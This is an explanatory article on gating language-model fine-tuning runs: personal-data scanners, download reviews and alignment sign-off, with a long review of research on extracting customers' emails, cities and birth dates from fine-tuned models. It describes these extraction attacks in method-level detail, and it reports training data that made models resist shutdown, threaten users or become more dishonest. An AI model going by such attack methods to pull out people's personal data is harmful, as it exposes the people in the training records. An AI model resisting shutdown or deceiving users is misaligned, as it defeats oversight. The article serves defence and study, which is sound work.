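# Checks before fine-tuning a language model: personal data, large model downloads and alignment sign-off

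## Fine-tuning and the points where a check can stop it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies do it to fit a general model to one job, such as answering customers in a house style or sorting incoming documents. The examples often come from a company's own records, which contain information about real people, and a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of what it trained on. The starting model is usually a very large download from another organisation. Training on a narrow set of examples can also change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover.

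An organisation can check for each of these risks before the run starts. A scanner can search the examples for personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person (American sources often say personally identifiable information, or PII). A workflow can hold a large model download until someone reviews it. A named person or body can give an alignment sign-off, which is a recorded decision that the run's data, training objective and evaluation plan are acceptable for the model's behaviour. A model is aligned if it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Each check acts as a gate, so the next step of the workflow can't run until the check returns a result. Companies that train models on their own machines and providers that run fine-tuning jobs for customers can both use these gates.

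### Models, weights and adapters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training starts from random weights and changes them step by step so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text.

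Apertus is a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the team trained the larger model on roughly 2 trillion more tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on preferences between answers. These later stages turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. A company that downloads and fine-tunes such a model therefore adds to the developer's fine-tuning and can undo some of it.

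Apertus is an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines this as a model whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model. A closed model's weights stay on the provider's machines, so a customer who wants to fine-tune it has to send the examples there.

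In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt *x* with a desired response *y*. The training program computes how probable the current model finds each token of the response, and adjusts the weights to make

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

smaller, where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The formula counts every token alike. A polite closing line lowers the loss once the model has learned it, and so does a customer's telephone number. It does not take much data to have an effect, either: OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements from 50 to 100.

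Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model does. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual alternative, low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large matrix of original weights, W, as it is, and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + γBA

γ is a fixed scaling number. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If the narrow side of A and B (the rank) is 16, they have 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers in total, one for every 256 in W. A and B form the adapter, a small file that changes the behaviour of the large model it is loaded onto. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so an adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, an engineer can merge BA permanently into W.

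Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA, despite the small size of its adapters, matched full fine-tuning in experiments on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. A small adapter can also change a model's behaviour substantially. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have produced misbehaviour far outside the training topic with a single rank-1 adapter.

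### A run from download to deployment

For example, a company with 50,000 closed customer-support tickets might want a model to draft its replies. It picks an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and plans to train a LoRA adapter on the tickets. At 2 bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights take up about 140 GB. Real models of this class are about that size. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bigtensor* (jsulz) lists 70.6 billion parameters for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which comes to 141 GB. Swiss AI, the Apertus project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 72 billion for the larger Apertus 1.5, which comes to 144 GB.

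| Step | Gate before the next step | What there is to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a base model | Download gate | Publisher, licence, file names and sizes, published test results |
| Download it and assemble the training file | Personal-data gate | The full text of the 50,000 tickets |
| Set the training objective | Alignment sign-off | Training file, objective, settings, evaluation plan, the base model's own test results |
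| Start the job | None | Training loss while the job runs |
| Evaluate | Alignment sign-off on the resulting model | The fine-tuned model's answers |
| Deploy | None | The model's behaviour in use |

The least information is available at the download gate, because the weights are still on someone else's server. According to a user in the forum thread *How can I tell the size of a model before downloading it?*, the dry-run option of Hugging Face's command-line tool lists the exact files a download would fetch and their total size. For a 70-billion-parameter model, PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* shows weights split into 30 files, most of them between 4.3 and 4.7 GB, along with a licence, a use policy and some small configuration files. The licence is worth reading at this point. Apertus, for example, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use (CSCS, 2026). Publishers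 sometimes add their own gate, and Xu and colleagues describe one for Apertus that records the downloader's agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

Next the company exports its tickets into a training file, with the customer's message as the prompt and the support agent's reply as the response. The personal-data gate scans the finished file before the job starts. It has much more relevant information than the download gate, because the file contains every name, address and order number that could enter training. But the file must not change after the scan. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If the gate records the hash of the file it scanned, the program that starts the job can compute the hash again and stop if the two differ.

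The training objective determines how the run uses the training data. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate the responses in the data. Other methods train on pairs of better and worse answers, or score the model's own attempts. Someone also has to choose settings such as the adapter's rank and the number of passes through the data. The sign-off before training comes once these choices are firm, and it includes approval of an evaluation plan. OpenAI advises customers to set up their tests before investing in fine-tuning, and to hold back part of the dataset to compare the new model with the old one.

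Ordinary tools already stop at about this point, though for other reasons. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) is a tutorial in which a coding agent prepares the whole run. The agent inspects the dataset's format and reports READY or INCOMPATIBLE for each training method. It then shows the planned hardware, running time, cost and output name, and asks "Should I submit?" An organisation could attach all its gates to that question, using a hook (a small program that runs automatically before a step) or an approval step. In the tutorial, the person approves a charge of about 30 cents. The format check looks for correctly named columns, so it would pass a file full of home addresses. The workflow also uploads the finished model to the user's Hugging Face account automatically, so the one approval covers both training and publication.

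A fine-tuned model can be tested only after the job ends. OpenAI then assesses each customer's model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many test examples in a category fail. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can create no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft, for example, announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that current customers of its Foundry platform could keep training those two models.

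### Three outcomes and two errors

A gate can allow the next step, hold it for a person, or refuse it. The support company might allow a file in which the scanner finds nothing, hold one that contains names, and refuse one that contains payment-card numbers. A hold makes sense when a person can find out something the program cannot, such as whether "Jordan" in a ticket is a customer or a country. A hold is a poor choice when the reviewer has only the scanner's findings to go on.

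The gate can stop a run that should have gone ahead (a false alarm) or let through a run that it should have stopped (a miss). Stricter rules usually reduce misses but cause more false alarms.

For the scanner behind the personal-data gate, two standard measures express the same trade. Precision is the share of the scanner's findings that really are personal data. Recall is the share of the real items that it finds. Suppose a sample of tickets contains 200 items of personal data, and the scanner reports 180 findings, of which 150 are correct:

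precision = correct findings ÷ all findings = 150 ÷ 180 ≈ 83%

recall = correct findings ÷ all real items = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

The scanner has raised 30 false alarms and missed 50 items. Precision is easier to measure than recall, since a reviewer need only check the 180 findings. To measure recall, someone has to read the whole sample by hand and find the 50 missed items.

These figures count items, but the gate holds or releases a whole file, so a check can miss some items and the gate can still correctly hold the file. With 150 correct findings in a small sample, it will certainly do so. The harm comes afterwards, if someone removes the reported items and releases the file as clean with the 50 missed items still in it.

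### What no check before training can inspect

The checks before training all inspect inputs, because the fine-tuned model does not exist yet. The company can test the base model once the download finishes, but fine-tuning will change its behaviour. A clean scan is therefore evidence about the training file, and a sign-off at this stage is a judgement about a plan.

Sometimes a reviewer can see from the training data that fine-tuning is risky. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as the support company's model, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers in the paper's test rose from 0.0% to 40.7%. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour across unrelated ones. A reviewer might not have predicted how broadly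 the model's behaviour would change, but could well have objected to the data.

Ordinary-looking data is harder to judge. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets that read like normal training examples but produce unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. The search produced 6,575 such datasets, from runs that mostly used about 150 examples each. Machine-learning researchers then read a selection and chose, from a list of eight behaviours, one they thought the data would induce. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, which scores that high because many of the datasets induce several behaviours. A frontier language model was right in 86% of trials.

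An actual sign-off would be harder, since the reviewer would not have a list of eight possibilities that includes the answer. But the result is also too pessimistic, because the search selected datasets for being surprising and so cannot show how often a normal business file has such effects. Many of the effects were modest, some did not recur when the team repeated the training, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Such effects do occur in practice, though. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was found after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. Anthropic left that training out of the next version.

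Sometimes the text contains nothing a reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the obsession. The data in these experiments comes from another model, so tickets written by people probably carry less of this risk than machine-written replies.

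Running the data through the base model reveals more than reading it does. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that averages the base model's internal activations over a training set, adds that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and measures how the answers shift. For data with a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted that the model would name pandas 25.8% of the time, up from 13.4%, and fine-tuning produced 30.0%. Neither keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o detected anything in the data. The prediction took about 450 seconds to compute, compared with roughly 2,500 for the training run. Other predictions were much worse. The method predicted a rate of 22.0% for a preference for Ronald Reagan, but training produced 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%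 after training. The paper also reports the best result from a range of strengths for the added signal, and a reviewer with no trained model to compare against would not know which strength's prediction to trust.

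## What a fine-tuned model reveals about people in its training data

A language model has memorized a string if training has made that exact string much more probable than it would otherwise be. If a company's training file contains personal data, someone who can query the finished model may be able to extract memorized strings that include it. Several research groups have measured how often this works. The success rate depends on where the data sits in the training examples, what the attacker already knows, and how the company trains the model.

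### How training makes a string more likely

Suppose one of the support company's replies confirms a customer's ten-digit telephone number, and that each digit is one token. Before fine-tuning, the model gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, which is no better than chance. The whole number then has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and adds −10 × ln 0.1 ≈ 23 to the loss. Training lowers the loss by making each digit more likely after the text that precedes it. If every digit reaches 0.9, the number adds only about 1 to the loss, and its probability rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the model would write it out in roughly one attempt in three when given the same preceding text. This is an extreme case, but much smaller increases can help an attacker who ranks many candidate numbers by their probability.

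Furukawa and Oprea (2026) explain in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* that the loss normally covers only the response, so personal data there is a direct training target. Personal data in the prompt has an indirect effect, because the model reads it while learning to predict the response but isn't rewarded for producing it. When the support company's agents greet customers by name, read back order numbers or confirm addresses, they copy personal data from the prompt into the response, where it becomes a target. Some runs train on whole documents instead, so every token is a target.

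### Extracting anything, or finding one person's details

An untargeted attack collects whatever personal data the model will produce, about anyone. Nils Lukas and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 on fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sampling large amounts of text and searching it for personal data. In *PATCH* (2025), Hughes, Duddu and colleagues followed the same procedure with six small models (117 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that they had fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They sent each model 10,000 empty prompts and searched the output for names, locations and mentions of race. To exclude items the models could already produce before fine-tuning, they also sampled each one 50,000 times beforehand and ignored every item found in those samples.

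The fine-tuned models revealed between 3.0% and 11.0% of the items of personal data in their training data. Between 38.6% and 60.8% of the items they produced were in that data, but an attacker reading the output would have no direct way to tell which ones. These figures are approximate because an automatic tagger with an accuracy of about 86% labelled the personal data.

A list of real names is of limited use to someone who wants a particular customer's address. Furukawa and Oprea studied targeted attacks, which start from a known person and try to reconstruct that person's details. Such an attack succeeds only if it links the right detail to the right name.

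### Reconstructing the details of a named person

Furukawa and Oprea wanted to measure only what fine-tuning adds, so they invented the people in their training data. They took real medical and legal questions posted on Reddit, along with the answers, and assigned each question to an invented person whose age, sex and history fitted it. A language model then extended each exchange with tasks that need personal details, such as an email to the person's doctor or a court filing, so that the assistant's replies would contain them. On average, each person appears in 2.69 medical conversations or 2.52 legal ones. Furukawa and Oprea then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, and kept the version after five passes through the data, which had the lowest loss on held-out examples.

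The attacker always knows the person's name and, with nothing else to go on, prompts the model with a sentence such as "The date of birth of [name] is". The attack does not simply take the model's first answer. It builds many complete candidates token by token and ranks them by their total probability. This matters because a correct answer can start badly. For a date of birth, "12/1" may look more likely than "12/3" at first, while the finished "12/31" is more likely than "12/11". For cities and dates, the attack then corrects for answers that are common in general:

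score = log p(candidate | prompt with the name) − log p(candidate | prompt without it)

A city gets a high score if including the name makes the model more likely to suggest it, so a large city that the model would suggest for anybody gets a low score.

Furukawa and Oprea report how often the correct answer is among the attack's top 5, 25 or 50 guesses. They also vary what the attacker knows besides the name. The results for the top 50 on the medical data are:

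| The attacker also knows | Email | City | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.85% | 15.74% | 0.19% |
| Age, sex and similar attributes | 21.10% | 20.85% | 1.46% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 21.02% | 19.79% | 0.35% |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 20.73% | 20.00% | 0.44% |
| The subject and format of the data | 21.10% | 22.30% | 0.19% |
| The full record without personal data | 20.78% | 22.63% | 2.56% |

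Email recall rises by about five points when the attacker knows anything extra about the person, and the kind of knowledge hardly matters. A few words about the person's symptoms, which a colleague or relative could easily know, work as well as the whole record. Recall of dates of birth stays close to zero throughout. It is highest when the attacker has the full record or knows the person's age, which narrows down the year.

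### What the model could guess before fine-tuning

An email address can often be guessed from a name, and a model that has never seen the training file can do so too. The invented addresses in this experiment come from a program that builds them out of the person's name, usually with extra letters or digits. Furukawa and Oprea therefore ran the same attack on the base model. These are the results when the attacker knows only the name, with the base model's figure first and the fine-tuned model's second:

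| Model and data | Detail | Top 5 | Top 25 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | Email | 2.54% → 4.64% | 6.57% → 14.10% | 7.88% → 15.85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | City | 0.44% → 2.48% | 7.14% → 9.18% | 11.08% → 15.74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal | Email | 1.82% → 5.12% | 5.04% → 12.73% | 6.12% → 14.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical | Email | 3.18% → 4.55% | 5.00% → 12.27% | 5.45% → 13.18% |
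| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical | City | 0.65% → 2.59% | 2.91% → 7.77% | 2.91% → 8.09% |

The base model could achieve about half of the headline figure of 15.85% without any fine-tuning. Its share was larger still for cities in the legal data, where the attack placed the right city in its top 50 in 35.95% of attempts, compared with 30.38% for the base model. Furukawa and Oprea had already left out New York and Los Angeles because the base model suggested them for nearly everyone.

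They treat the remaining gain as evidence of memorization, but some of it may have a more harmless cause. Fine-tuning also teaches a model what addresses in the dataset generally look like and which cities are common in it, which would improve its guesses even about people who are not in the dataset. To separate the two effects, one would compare the fine-tuned model with one trained on similar data without the person in question.

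*Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a control of this kind. It tests an attack on a model fine-tuned to summarize medical notes. The attacker knows a few terms from a patient's record, such as "hypertension", and wants to find out whether the record also mentions another, such as "osteoarthritis". The attack divides the probability that the target model gives this term by the probability from a second model whose training data did not include the patient. A high ratio suggests that the term is in the record. With Qwen2 7B, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of absent terms, the attack correctly flagged 9.5% of the terms that were present. That is nearly five times the rate expected by chance, so the attack can still detect information about individuals under the stricter comparison. The signal about any one patient is weak, however, since the attack missed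 more than 90% of the terms that were present.

### Model size and access

Larger models leaked more personal data in Furukawa and Oprea's tests, which compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 against an attacker who knew the person's name and a summary of their symptoms. Fine-tuning changed top-5 recall of email addresses by −0.61 points in the model with 3 billion parameters, +4.78 points at 7 billion and +13.84 points at 14 billion. All three used the same training settings, which may have suited one size better than another, and three models are limited evidence of a trend. Still, the results suggest a higher risk for the support company, whose model has 70 billion parameters. The model family also matters. Fine-tuning raised recall of email addresses about as much in Llama 3.1 8B as in Qwen2.5 7B, but very little in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

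The attack needs the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Anyone who has the weights can compute these, so a company that publishes its adapter gives an attacker everything required if the base model is also public. An attacker who has only a chat window can't see the probabilities and would have to sample many answers instead. In the name-only test on medical data, ordinary sampling found 4.03% of email addresses within 50 guesses, about a quarter of what the full attack found.

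Programming interfaces give an attacker partial access to a model. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash returns probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step but can't score a candidate that the attacker supplies. Furukawa and Oprea adapted the attack to these limits, and fine-tuning still raised the share of email addresses found in the top 50 guesses from 5.45% to 13.18%. Keeping the weights on a provider's servers therefore protects personal data only partially.

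These rates apply to a real company only to a limited extent because the people in the datasets are invented. Nearly every conversation in the two datasets includes a task that calls for personal details, so the files probably contain a higher proportion of personal data than most business records. Real email addresses also follow different patterns from generated ones, and a real person's details may be on the public web, where the base model could have learned them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to connect a person with an email address from a few appearances in a modest training file, but it can't be used to calculate a leakage rate for the support company's 50,000 tickets.

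### Personal data that appears only in the prompt

If the support company removed every personal detail from its agents' replies, the customers' messages would still contain many. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this situation, partly on real patients' records. Their largest private dataset consists of 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, and the model's task was to write each patient's follow-up plan. The researchers masked all the personal data they detected in the plans, so that names remained only in the input.

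The attacker has a copy of a summary with the names removed. They give the model the 50 tokens just before a missing name, sometimes with the name's first letter, and check whether the model continues correctly. Without the first letter, Llama 3.2 1B supplied one correct name before fine-tuning and an average of 0.8 afterwards, over five training runs. With the first letter, the number of correct completions rose from 25 to an average of 45.6. These included 15 different names before fine-tuning and an average of 14 afterwards, so the fine-tuned model was repeating much the same small set of names more often. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning reduced the correct completions from 83 to 48.

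These results fit the expectation that data in the prompt has a weaker effect. Szep and colleagues do not state whether they excluded the input tokens from the training loss. If they included them, the names were direct targets, and the low counts are more reassuring than they look. But they trained small adapters on models of at most 12 billion parameters, and their simple attack probably finds less than a determined attacker would.

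Other tests directly instructed the model to recover confidential text. With one such prompt, the fine-tuned 1B model produced 46,186 matches with names somewhere in the dataset, while the base model produced 45,637. Almost all the matches must therefore be names that the model would have written without fine-tuning, and reporting only the first figure would have made the leak look far worse than it was.

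### Duplicates, adapters and the length of training

The support company can choose how many copies of a record its file contains, how large an adapter to train and how many passes to make. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, measured the effect of all three. They mixed medical records from a research collection into sets of medical questions and answers, and repeated 30% of the records ten times. After training, they gave each model the beginning of a passage from a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. With LoRA adapters of different ranks on Llama 3.2 3B, they found:

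| Adapter rank | Exact copying, records included once | Exact copying, records included ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21.05% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.42% | 37.35% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 48.95% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 49.81% | 53.0% |

At rank 256, the model copied repeated records 86 times as often as single ones. From rank 16 to rank 64, copying of repeated records rose from 0.31% to 21.05%, with no gain in accuracy. The researchers also lowered the learning rate and raised the adapter's scaling factor as the rank grew, so rank may not explain all of the increase. Reviewers still have good reason to ask why a run needs a high rank.

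Full fine-tuning generally led to more copying than LoRA, but the difference varied a lot between datasets. On a 0-to-1 score for approximate copying, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.55 with full fine-tuning and 0.17 with LoRA on legal texts, but 0.55 and 0.50 on financial ones. Longer training also increased copying. In runs where three participants trained separately and combined their updates, copying rose over successive rounds. Bossy and colleagues found that in an ordinary run of Llama 3.2 3B, copying kept increasing after accuracy had stopped improving noticeably, so a company could stop training at that point while losing little accuracy.

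Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying with LoRA, even when every example appeared 20 times. With full fine-tuning at that level of duplication, more than half of the generated samples paraphrased training text. Bossy and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 models in that test were too small to memorize much through an adapter. The two papers disagree less than this explanation implies, because Wang and Li used rank 16 for the comparison, and Bossy and colleagues also saw very little copying at that rank. Wang and Li's attack was also weaker, because it let the models generate text freely, while Bossy and colleagues prompted them with up to 500 tokens of the real record.

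The evidence on duplication appears contradictory. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link between how often a detail appeared and whether the attack succeeded, although no detail in their data appeared ten times or more. In the hospital summaries, Szep and colleagues found that a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often their attack extracted it. Both studies counted details repeated in differing texts, whereas Bossy and colleagues repeated whole records word for word. Exact copies give the model the same preceding text each time, so each copy strengthens the same prediction, which probably explains most of the difference in results. Support tickets can contain both kinds of repetition. A customer's name may appear in several unrelated tickets, and a long email thread may quote the same message, with the same signature and telephone number, in every reply.

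## How a scanner finds personal data in a training file

Personal data comes in many forms, so most scanners combine several methods. For example, a card number has a fixed format and a check digit, but a surname has neither. The methods that need the least computation look only at file and column names, while those that need the most run every record through a language model. Methods that read the text itself usually report spans, which are stretches of text with a start, an end and a type, such as "characters 0 to 10, person".

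| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on names | File paths, file names, column headings | A suspicion about a whole file or column |
| Patterns | The text as a string of characters | Spans with a known format, such as card numbers |
| Named-entity recognition | Words in their sentences | Spans that name people, places and similar things |
| Token classifier | Every token with its neighbours | Spans in a fixed set of categories |
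| Prompted language model | A whole record and written instructions | A list of items in any category the instructions describe |

### Rules on file and column names

The scanner can compare a pattern with a file's path or column headings without opening the file, so this check takes very little computing. *The Two Best Ways to Scan for PII in Your Data Warehouse* (vrajat, 2021) suggests the pattern `^.*(ssn|social).*$` for finding columns of American social security numbers. It matches any heading that contains "ssn" or "social", such as "customer_ssn". That includes "classname", which could easily be a heading in a software company's bug reports. Headings can also be misleading, as in one set of patient records that vrajat describes, where the NAME column lists health insurance companies.

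A scanner can just as easily miss personal data. LatticeFlow AI's *Training Data Sanitisation*, which describes a commercial test for training files, includes two records from a file called zendesk-export-2024-q3.jsonl. One contains a customer's full name, date of birth and home address, and the other contains only a question about subscription plans. The file name identifies a helpdesk program, a quarter and a file type, so no rule based on it could separate the two records.

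Rules based on file names do more harm when they decide which files a scanner skips. Trivy searches files for passwords and access keys, among other things. An example rule in its *Configuration* applies only to paths ending in .sh and has an exception for every .txt file. LatticeFlow AI gives the example of an exported engineering page, deployments.txt, that includes a database address with the administrator's password in it. A scanner with that exception would miss the password. A suspicious name is therefore a good reason to hold a file, but files still need to be scanned when their names look harmless.

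### Patterns, checksums and context words

A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings. Microsoft's *Example 6*, a tutorial for the open-source scanner Presidio, uses `\b\d{5}(?:\-\d{4})?\b` to find American ZIP codes. `\d{5}` stands for five digits, the part in parentheses allows a hyphen and four more digits, and `\b` requires the edge of a word. The scanner returns every match in the text, including any five-digit order number.

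Some identifiers contain a checksum, which rules out most numbers that merely have the right length. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. For 5555 5555 5555 4444, which payment companies publish for testing, the steps are:

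| Step | Digits 1–4 | Digits 5–8 | Digits 9–12 | Digits 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 5 | 4 4 4 4 |
| Double every second digit | 10 5 10 5 | 10 5 10 5 | 10 5 10 5 | 8 4 8 4 |
| Subtract 9 where needed | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 1 5 1 5 | 8 4 8 4 |
| Add up | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The total is 60, so the number passes. Only one final digit gives a multiple of 10, which means one random number in ten also passes. If each of the support company's 50,000 tickets contained a random 16-digit parcel number, a scanner that used only this check would mistake about 5,000 of those numbers for valid cards. The check can also make the scanner miss real card data. It rejects any card number with a single wrong digit, so if a customer mistypes one digit, the scanner will ignore the 15 correct ones. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule in Purview, another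 Microsoft product, that requires 14 to 19 digits and a passed Luhn check, and excludes numbers reserved for testing.

Many identifiers have no checksum. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists one for payment cards and international bank account numbers, but none for US social security numbers, which are simply nine digits. For these, the scanner can look for telling words nearby. In the ZIP code tutorial, the pattern alone gives a match a confidence score of only 0.01, because it is so weak. If a context word such as "zip" appears near the match, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises the result to a minimum of 0.4:

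new score = max(0.01 + 0.35, 0.4) = 0.4

Users can change both numbers. For example, an increase of 0.45 brings the score to 0.46. The context can also come from outside the text, such as from a column heading, so a column's name can help even where a rule based on the name alone would be unreliable.

Small differences in format can stop a pattern from matching. Nightfall AI, which sells scanners, says on its support page *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected* that its detector evaluates 4242-4242-4242-4242 but filters out 4242-4242 4242-4242, because the second mixes hyphens and spaces. People's names are a bigger problem because they have no format.

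Developers who prepare very large training sets often search only for personal data with a set format. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of 154 billion tokens from which the developers removed email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses (which identify devices on a network), card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses, but it does not list names. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports a similar search of posts and comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In 2,663,967 text fields, the scanner masked 13,373 items, including 7,203 cryptocurrency addresses, 541 social security numbers and 2 card numbers. It may have masked fewer card numbers than social security numbers partly because only card numbers have to pass the Luhn checksum.

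### Named-entity recognition in Presidio

Named-entity recognition can find names that don't match a set pattern. Developers train a model on sentences in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. The model then uses clues in each sentence to label names in new text. In "Please tell Okafor that the part has arrived", the words around "Okafor" suggest that it is a person's name, even if the model has never seen it before.

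Microsoft's Presidio combines a language-processing model with patterns. *Presidio Analyzer* describes how the model, by default one from the spaCy library, first splits the text into tokens, finds each word's dictionary form and marks named entities. Programs called recognizers then search the text, each for one or more types of personal data. Another program raises the scores of matches that have context words nearby. The output is a list of spans, each with a type and a score.

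Suppose a ticket reads "Maria Lopez, zip code 90210". The entity model should label "Maria Lopez" as a person, and the pattern recognizer from the tutorial labels "90210" as a ZIP code with a score of 0.4. Presidio then drops any match that scores below a threshold. Microsoft sets the default threshold at 0, so Presidio reports even the weakest matches. If the support company raised it to 0.5 to reduce false alarms, Presidio would omit the ZIP code even though the words "zip code" appear right before it. Scores from different recognizers also mean different things. A person chose the ZIP code pattern's base score of 0.01, while a trained model computes its own scores. A separate threshold for each type of personal data is therefore safer than one for all.

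An entity label also doesn't show whether a name is private. The label PERSON applies to a customer, the company's own support agent and the author of a manual. The earlier example of "Jordan" is harder because the model must first classify the word as a person or a country.

Most entity models can find only the types they were trained on, but some accept a list of types when they run. *Nemotron PII* (Steier, Manoel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one of these, NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII, on a message from a user who can't log in. Given labels such as "email" and "user_name", the model identifies "johndoe88" as a username with a score of 0.96, although no general pattern could distinguish that string from a product code.

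### A token classifier at work

A token classifier gives every token in a text a label, and a second step joins the labels into spans. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026 with weights that anyone can download. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token. It then replaced the output layer with one that scores privacy labels, and changed the model so that each token's label can depend on the text after it as well as before it. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token. It can run on a laptop, so a company can scan its training file without sending it elsewhere.

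Privacy Filter sorts its findings into eight categories. Six cover details of private people: names, postal addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses and dates. The other two are account numbers and secrets, which include passwords and access keys. For each category, a token can begin a span (B), fall inside it (I), end it (E), or be a complete span (S). One more label, O, marks text outside any span. The model therefore computes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 scores for every token.

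OpenAI's example sentence is "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If each word is one token, the correct labels are:

| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-person | E-person | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

The simplest way to choose labels would be to take the highest score for each token separately, but this can produce impossible sequences. Suppose the model gave the last three tokens these scores, which are invented for illustration and leave out the other seven categories:

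| Token | O | B-address | I-address | E-address | S-address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 | **2.0** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3rd | **1.5** | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| St. | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **2.0** | 0.6 |

Taking the highest-scoring label for each token gives B, O, E, which is invalid because it marks the beginning and end of an address but places the middle outside it. Privacy Filter instead chooses the valid sequence with the highest total score. B, I, E scores 2.0 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 5.2, compared with 3.0 for O, O, O, so the program reports "12 3rd St." as one address.

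Comparing every label sequence would take too long, since seven tokens with 33 possible labels each allow about 43 billion combinations. The Viterbi algorithm instead moves through the text one token at a time. For each of the 33 labels the current token could have, it keeps only the best sequence ending in that label. It can discard the lower-scoring ones because any later labels would add the same amount to each score. Each new token therefore requires at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons, however long the text is.

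Users can adjust the balance between precision and recall at this stage without retraining the model. Six settings, called transition biases, add to or subtract from a sequence's total for steps such as entering a span, continuing one or staying in ordinary text. In the example, a penalty of 2.5 for entering a span would reduce the address sequence's total from 5.2 to 2.7. That is below the 3.0 for ordinary text, so the scanner would miss the address. A bonus for entering a span makes the scanner flag weaker candidates, including more false alarms. Favouring recall is usually acceptable when a person reviews the flagged files.

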